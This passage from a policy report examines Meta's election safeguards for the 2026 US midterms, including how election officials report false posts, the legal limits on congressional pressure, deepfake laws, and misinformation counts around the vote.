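Meta also did not say how many of the 40,000 staff it cited worked on American elections. The figure stayed about the same between 2022 and 2024, although Meta cut 21,000 jobs over that period, some of them in trust and safety, the department that handles harmful content. A spokesperson said in September 2024 that 40,000 was more than Meta had in the 2020 cycle, according to CNBC's *Meta’s misinformation problem has local election officials struggling* (2024). The 2022 figure of "hundreds" came closer to what the lawmakers wanted, but Meta gave no comparable number for 2026.

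### A false post about a polling place

Suppose a county clerk sees a Facebook post in October 2026 claiming that the Oak Street polling place has closed and that its voters should go to a school across town. The claim is false, so Meta's rules require the company to remove the post.

The clerk can report the post through the same menu as any other user. By June 2026, language models were handling about half of Meta's review requests, so a model might decide on the report, and it couldn't determine from the post alone where people on Oak Street vote.

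A clerk reporting a false post would do better to reach someone at Meta who knows that the report comes from the election authority. In 2024 Meta told CNBC that officials had "multiple channels", including teams responsible for particular states and regions. Meta's 2026 plan explains how officials can send voting alerts, but it doesn't explain how they can report a false post, the subject of question 5.

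Taylor Kinnerup, who handled communications for the recorder's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, told CNBC that she was not aware of the channel and could not recall any direct communication from Meta in her year in the job. Maricopa is home to more than half of Arizona's population and has been a center of false claims of election fraud since 2020, so Meta should have made reaching its officials a high priority.

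Larger offices may get more help. Jeramy Gray, a senior election official in Los Angeles County, said Meta had recently formed a team to assist his office. He called Meta the "most mature" of the big platforms, though not a "model partner". He wanted it to contact officials three or four months before a national election. CNBC interviewed only about a dozen officials, so their experiences may not be typical.

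In July 2024 a former precinct official emailed Derek Bowens, the elections director of Durham County, North Carolina, about a false post that was spreading widely on Facebook. It told voters to ask for a new ballot if a poll worker wrote anything on theirs, saying the writing would invalidate it. Facebook had marked the same claim as false in 2020 and linked to a USA Today fact-check, but Bowens saw no warning on the 2024 post.

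The state elections board issued a correction on August 2. Nearly eight weeks later, users in several states were still sharing the claim in unlabeled posts. When CNBC sent Meta some of the posts, the company forwarded them to fact-checkers.

Meta's policy bans false claims about whether a vote will be counted, so it might have been expected to remove the posts instead. If Meta handled the same claim the same way in 2026, it would have no American fact-checkers to send it to. Unless Meta removed the posts, they would stay up, at most with a Community Note.

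Bowens was cautious about removal. He said that election rules differ between states and that the claim "may very well be true in another state". A national team without local advice could therefore remove a true claim or leave a false one up.

There is no public average for how quickly Meta answers election officials. Kinnerup spent months exchanging emails with the company before the July 2024 primary because her office's Facebook and Instagram accounts had become unlinked. In Ireland, where the Electoral Commission had a channel agreed in advance, Facebook took almost 12 hours to remove the fake news bulletin. After Meta suspended the No Kings account in October 2026, the No Kings Coalition waited about 90 minutes for a reply. None of these cases involved an American official reporting a false post in 2026, but they suggest that a report made on the morning of an election could easily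 come too late, since a 12-hour delay would take up most of the time the polls are open.

The clerk can also post a correction, but few people may see it. In 2024 the official Facebook account of Scott McDonell, the clerk of Dane County, Wisconsin, had 608 followers. "If I link to a story about election security, three people will see it," he told CNBC. A voting alert could reach many more residents, but Bowens had not known the tool existed. Meta said it had been training officials since February 2024.

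Officials would be even less likely to stop the Oak Street rumor on WhatsApp, where neither they nor Meta can read private messages. WhatsApp labels a message "Forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of five or more chats. Meta says on its standing elections page that people can also send suspicious messages to fact-checking organizations in countries including the US, but the page's list of organizations and their phone numbers has no American entry.

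### The smaller federal role

In earlier elections, the clerk could also turn to the federal government for help. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center helped local officials prepare for and respond to threats. Three Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the Trump administration had stopped funding the center, and that CISA had no plan to send out election security advisers, although Congress had provided money for them (Office of Sen. Alex Padilla, *Padilla, Warner, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations*, 2026).

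They complained that, less than six months before the vote, federal agencies had taken no meaningful steps to share information promptly with election officials or private companies. A lack of such sharing could hurt Meta as well as the clerk. If the Oak Street post were one of fifty nearly identical posts about polling places in fifty counties, each clerk might see only one. A national center that received reports from all of them could notice the pattern and warn Meta that someone was coordinating the posts.

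The senators belong to the opposition party and were describing preparations in the spring. But the problem apparently remained in September, when Democrats in Congress were still pressing the Department of Homeland Security to fund help for state and local officials. They warned that "time is running out" (McLaughlin, 2026, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*).

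The clerk could still write directly to Meta after losing federal help, and the loss made this route more important, especially for small counties without their own security staff. Meta (2022) had said it met regularly with the two national associations of state election officials. Such meetings could partly replace the federal channels, but Meta did not mention them in its 2026 plan.

Election groups wrote in a June 2026 open letter, published by Verified Voting (2026), that rules against voting misinformation work only if platforms enforce them consistently and quickly. Meta's list of banned claims has hardly changed, so the more important unknown is how it enforces the list.

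### Real names and bots

In Question 6, the lawmakers asked how Meta enforces Facebook's "real-name" policy and what proof of identity it demands. The policy requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life. Meta's elections page describes an identity check only for people who run political or social issue ads. Someone who posts the Oak Street rumor without paying to promote it would not face that check.

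Requiring identification from everyone would make it harder to run fifty fake accounts. It would also give Meta identity documents for a very large number of people, and it could deter users with good reasons for privacy, such as an election worker who has received threats. Checking only accounts that behave suspiciously would be less intrusive.

Meta says it stops millions of fake accounts every day before anyone finishes creating them. This figure counts blocked attempts, not the fake accounts that get through. One person with a simple program could greatly increase it by making a million failed attempts in a day. The share of active accounts that are fake would be more useful to voters. Facebook had over 200 million daily users in the US and Canada at the end of 2023, so if only 1% were fake, there would be more than 2 million fake accounts.

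Meta relies partly on victims to report impersonation. It says in its midterm plan that it removes impostor accounts when people report that someone is impersonating them or somebody else. A county clerk would have to find a fake page that uses the county's name before reporting it.

### Who controls a page

Question 7 asked what the owners of unpaid pages must disclose. Meta says it shows "the confirmed owner and locations" of Facebook Pages. For Instagram accounts with large audiences, it shows information such as the country where the account is located. Meta described the same disclosures in 2022.

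This partly answers the question, since users can see some information about who runs a page even if it never buys an ad. But Meta doesn't explain on its elections page how it confirms an owner or how large an Instagram audience must be to qualify. If the invented influencer Emily Hart had enough followers, her account information should have shown India unless her creator had disguised his location, but few followers were likely to check it.

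A page owner's name can also reveal little. If a company called Oak Street Media LLC owns a page, readers may still not know who owns the company or pays for its posts.

When accounts work together to hide who runs them, Meta can remove the whole network as coordinated inauthentic behavior. It bases these removals on that deception, so it can act even if the network posts only opinions or true news stories.

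Meta's published total of removed networks is a poor measure of its recent work. Meta had removed more than 200 by late 2023, and gave the total as 200 in February 2026. At the earlier average of almost 30 a year, the total would have passed 260 by then. Meta may have removed fewer networks a year since 2023, or it may not have updated a round number. Even an exact count would not show how large the networks were or how many Meta had missed.

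The midterm plan mentions only foreign influence operations, but the 2022 and 2024 fact sheets also covered domestic ones. Meta's standing elections page still includes domestic operations, so the policy probably did not change. The difference between foreign and domestic operations matters in a case like Aisha Wahab's, where the suspicious accounts attacking her could have been run from another country, from a rival's office or by unconnected people who disliked her.

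## What Congress could do, and what followed the letter

Meta had no legal duty to answer the lawmakers' nine questions. Any member of Congress can write to a company and set a deadline, but the company faces no penalty for missing it. To force an answer, Congress needs a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. House committees issue subpoenas, and the majority party controls them. All 19 signers were in the minority in August 2026.

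In February 2023, soon after Republicans took control of the House, Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan subpoenaed Meta for its communications with the government about moderating content. That July he scheduled a vote on holding Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress, then called it off when Meta produced more documents.

### What federal law required

No federal law in 2026 required Meta to check facts, remove false claims about an election or label deepfakes of candidates. Reporting on a March letter from Senator Mark Warner, the trade publication MeriTalk noted that the US still had no comprehensive law on AI-generated political deepfakes.

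Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects Meta from most lawsuits over what its users post. If a deepfake defames a candidate, the candidate can sue the person who made it, but generally not Meta for hosting it. The section also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. It does not cover federal crimes or content that Meta itself creates, so it may protect Meta less for images from its own AI generator.

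The First Amendment limits only the government, so Meta may delete a lawful post that Congress could not order it to delete. Most political falsehoods are lawful, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection just by being false. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court also treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feed as expression, so a law ordering Meta to bring back fact-checking would face a serious challenge.

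A narrow law against lies about when, where and how to vote would be easier to defend in court. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states could ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

Existing federal law mostly targets the people who deceive voters, not the platforms they use. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey of conspiring against voters' rights after he posted images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

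One federal deepfake law applied to Meta by the time of the midterms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover other deepfakes, such as a fake video of a senator mocking farmers.

### State deepfake laws

States have tried to fill the gap. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) counted more than 30 differing state frameworks and reported that federal courts had struck down laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds.

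The California litigation is the most relevant to Meta. In 2024 the state passed one law requiring large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, and another letting people sue those who distributed them. The challengers included X and the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law because it conflicted with Section 230, and the second because it violated the First Amendment. A state that wants to make Meta act on deepfakes therefore has to overcome both Section 230 and the First Amendment, although courts elsewhere may rule differently.

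A narrower Texas law from 2019 makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake videos of James Talarico appeared in March and June, months before the November vote. A short window restricts less speech but leaves campaigns free to use deepfakes for most of the year.

### The case against official pressure

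Officials who cannot order a platform to remove lawful speech may get the same result by pressuring it privately. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason to comply, and the person whose post is removed may never learn why. On this view, a letter from Congress demanding better safeguards against "misinformation" can be a step toward censorship.

Zuckerberg has supported part of this argument. In August 2024, he wrote to Jordan's committee that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" Meta in 2021 to "censor" content about covid, Roth reported for *The Verge*. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not being more outspoken about it. He also wrote that Meta had made the final decisions itself.

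The same letter described a case more directly related to elections. Before the 2020 vote, the FBI warned Meta about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. When the *New York Post* published a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, Meta sent it to fact-checkers and down-ranked it while waiting for their answer. Zuckerberg wrote that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Meta should not have down-ranked it. The FBI's warning was general, but it could influence Meta's decision without a request to act on the story.

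Republicans took up his complaint. In September 2024 Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, told the White House to "cease and desist" from any such pressure and asked for information about it, according to Elkind (2024).

The Supreme Court ruled on a lawsuit over this kind of pressure in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials who urged platforms to act against posts about covid and elections. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular restrictions on their posts and were likely to do so again. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, though the three dissenters thought they had.

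Two other decisions are more useful for judging the August letter. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not coerce a company into suppressing it. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had probably not coerced Amazon when she wrote a letter urging it to stop promoting a book on covid, partly because she had no power to punish the company on her own and had not threatened to. The signers of the August 2026 letter likewise threatened no penalty and could not have imposed one on their own.

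### Do the nine questions ask for removals?

The lawmakers' defenders can reply that asking for figures is different from demanding removals. The nine questions mostly support that reply, since Meta could answer all of them without removing or changing a post. The questions about staff, advertisers, paid influencers and page owners concern the company's resources and rules, not anyone's opinions.

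Questions 2 and 5 are less clear-cut. In question 2, the lawmakers asked how long Meta takes to remove AI-generated political content, much of which is lawful. Meta could most easily shorten that time by removing more content with less thought. Question 5 is about a channel for election officials to report posts. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* objected to a similar practice, in which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA forwarded election officials' reports to platforms. A channel limited to reports of false polling hours is easy to defend, but the lawmakers' phrase "misleading content about voting" could also cover an argument about whether mail ballots are secure.

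Besides asking questions, the letter's signers complained that Meta had relaxed the filters that removed false information and hate speech, so they evidently wanted stricter moderation. The complaint still counts as persuasion under *Vullo*, but it weakens the claim that they were only collecting facts.

Even a law that only requires companies to disclose facts can raise constitutional problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to speak on controversial subjects. Congress could face the same objection if it turned the letter's questions 2, 8 and 9 into permanent reporting requirements.

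The concern about official pressure also applies to the Trump administration, whose Justice Department got Meta to take down the Facebook page about immigration raids. A request from a department that can prosecute people is harder to refuse than one from 19 members of the House minority.

### The year's other letters

The August letter was one of several that year about AI, technology companies and the midterms.

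| Date | From | To | Main requests | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat | 17 companies, including Meta | Mark AI media, detect unmarked fakes, help people being impersonated | In October, Warner said companies had failed |
| May 13 | Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat | Seven AI companies, including Meta | Explain how chatbots avoid bias and errors about elections | Several companies replied |
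| June 17 | 24 civil society groups | Technology company executives | Bring back US fact-checking, keep people overseeing AI moderation, publish reports | Not known |
| August 17 | Representative Kevin Mullin and 18 other Democrats | Meta | Answer nine questions | No known public reply |
| October 20 | Senior Democrats | Social media companies and AI developers | Strengthen safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI | Not known |

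Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for specific measures and a public commitment to them, but set no deadline. According to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he wanted platforms to screen uploads for records of origin and develop ways to detect fakes without them. Instagram did badly at screening for these records in Indicator's audit that same month. Warner also asked platforms to keep a public database of AI media that broke their rules, which would have let outsiders check some of the enforcement that the August signers asked about.

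Lawler and Gottheimer were concerned with chatbots' answers to voters rather than users' posts. They gave the companies 30 days to explain their training data, reviews and audits. MeriTalk reported that they also wanted companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign websites. Although their letter was bipartisan, that request was more prescriptive about how companies should treat particular speech than any of the nine questions.

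The two men did get answers, and wrote in a July letter to four federal agencies (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026) that the companies had acknowledged the limits of voluntary safeguards. They named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic "and more" as companies they had written to, but did not mention Meta, so it is unclear whether Zuckerberg replied. They concluded that the problem needed a more coordinated public response.

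The civil society groups made the most direct request for fact-checking in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which urged platforms to return to professional fact-checking in the US. It also urged them to intervene more actively from 90 days before the election until officials certified the results, and to publish details of any reporting channel for election administrators, the subject of the lawmakers' question 5. Private groups can make such requests without raising the First Amendment problem because they have no government power.

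The October 20 letter came two weeks before the vote. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that the senders were senior lawmakers responsible for intelligence and election oversight. The next day Warner, who was running for reelection, called what was probably the same letter "fairly testy" and said it had gone to 25 companies. He said the companies had "hugely failed" to keep their promise to remove or clearly label AI election fakes, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*.

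### Meta's response

There is no known public reply from Meta to the nine questions, either by September 18 or since.

More letters followed Meta's suspension of the No Kings account in October. Five Democratic senators asked for answers by October 29, including whether a person or software had made the decision. They also requested records of any discussions between Meta and the Trump administration about the protests (IANS, *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout*, 2026). Mace had made a similar demand of the Biden White House two years earlier. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, pressed Meta for an explanation on October 26 (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity*, 2026).

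Events in Brazil show how differently Meta can respond to an authority that can punish it. In its October 15 order about President Lula's accounts, the country's electoral court threatened to fine Meta about $98,000 a day unless it treated both presidential candidates equally. Four days later, the court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate.

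Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). The company denied treating the candidates unequally. Prosecutors told the court that Meta still had not fully complied. Brazil's approach produced more information in days than the American letter is known to have produced in months. It also gave a court considerable control over how a platform handled political speech, which the First Amendment would make difficult in the US.

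### False content around the vote

Before election day, in October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, warned that the new safeguards were unproven. It called relying mainly on crowdsourced and automated oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition", Wallace reported in *Fortune*. Meta did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The best count of Meta's Community Notes comes from Mantzarlis, who collected 6,519 notes published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between October 4 and November 3. Meta told him that it published an average of 240 notes a day, roughly in line with his count. The program had averaged about six a day in its first five months.

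An AI model classified 1,669 of the notes as about US politics, or about 54 a day across the three platforms. Mantzarlis reviewed 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those. The number of political falsehoods corrected must be lower than 1,669, since many of the notes were not fact checks. A count of published notes also cannot measure what share of falsehoods the program caught.

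He could make the count only because a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard contained more notes than the 40 or so the dashboard displayed. Meta declined to comment on its plans for sharing data.

NewsGuard tracked false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms. By October 19 it had confirmed 382 appearances of 27 claims, with 55% of the appearances on X (EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026)). Meta's platforms could therefore have accounted for at most 45%, or about 170 appearances. A week later the total had reached 432 appearances of 32 claims, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). These figures count appearances, not views, so a post with ten views and one with a million could each count once.

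Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts sharing reports of power outages and machine errors on election day. The accounts suggested that someone had caused these problems to keep Republicans from voting. On election night, many of the same accounts began calling the results statistically implausible. The rumors of fraud faded after Trump told *The New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the election's honesty, but those did not spread widely online.

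Open Measures monitored several platforms and did not assess Meta separately. Its account offers little evidence that platform safeguards calmed the rumors, because the rumors subsided after a statement by the president. If he had rejected the results that night, the safeguards would have faced a much harder test.

Threats and hate speech also continued on Facebook after the vote. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* describes posts calling for armed conflict with Muslims and socialists, including one with a picture of a sniper and the words "Vote from the rooftops". Experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that such material had increased since platforms cut back moderation. The examples don't show how common violent posts were or how long Meta left them up.

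The same article reports that violent threats against ten candidates rose fivefold on X before the midterms. Meta's changes did not affect X, so some of the earlier increase on Facebook may also have come from the political climate.

### Inquiries in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of technology investigations that lawmakers have said they plan. In late November, the latest entries were about the chipmaker Nvidia and its reinstated chief executive, Jensen Huang. Three signers of the August letter, Greg Casar, Debbie Dingell and Seth Magaziner, were among those who responded to his return.

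Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, began by sending document preservation letters to 12 people close to Trump (CBS News, *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump*, 2026). The letters covered subjects such as corruption and misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters*, 2026). There is no known announcement of a congressional inquiry into Meta's election safeguards.

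The August signers will nevertheless be in a much stronger position. One of them, Joseph Morelle, has been the senior Democrat on the House Administration Committee, which oversees federal elections. If that committee sent Meta the same nine questions in 2027, it could follow up by subpoenaing staffing figures, removal times and data on Community Notes. The argument about official pressure would then be stronger than it was in August, particularly if the committee also demanded that Meta remove lawful posts.

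Congress may use subpoenas only to gather information for legitimate legislative work, so a subpoena could not force Meta to restore fact-checking or change its rules. If Meta refused to comply, the House could vote to hold it in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The House could sue instead, though such cases can take years.
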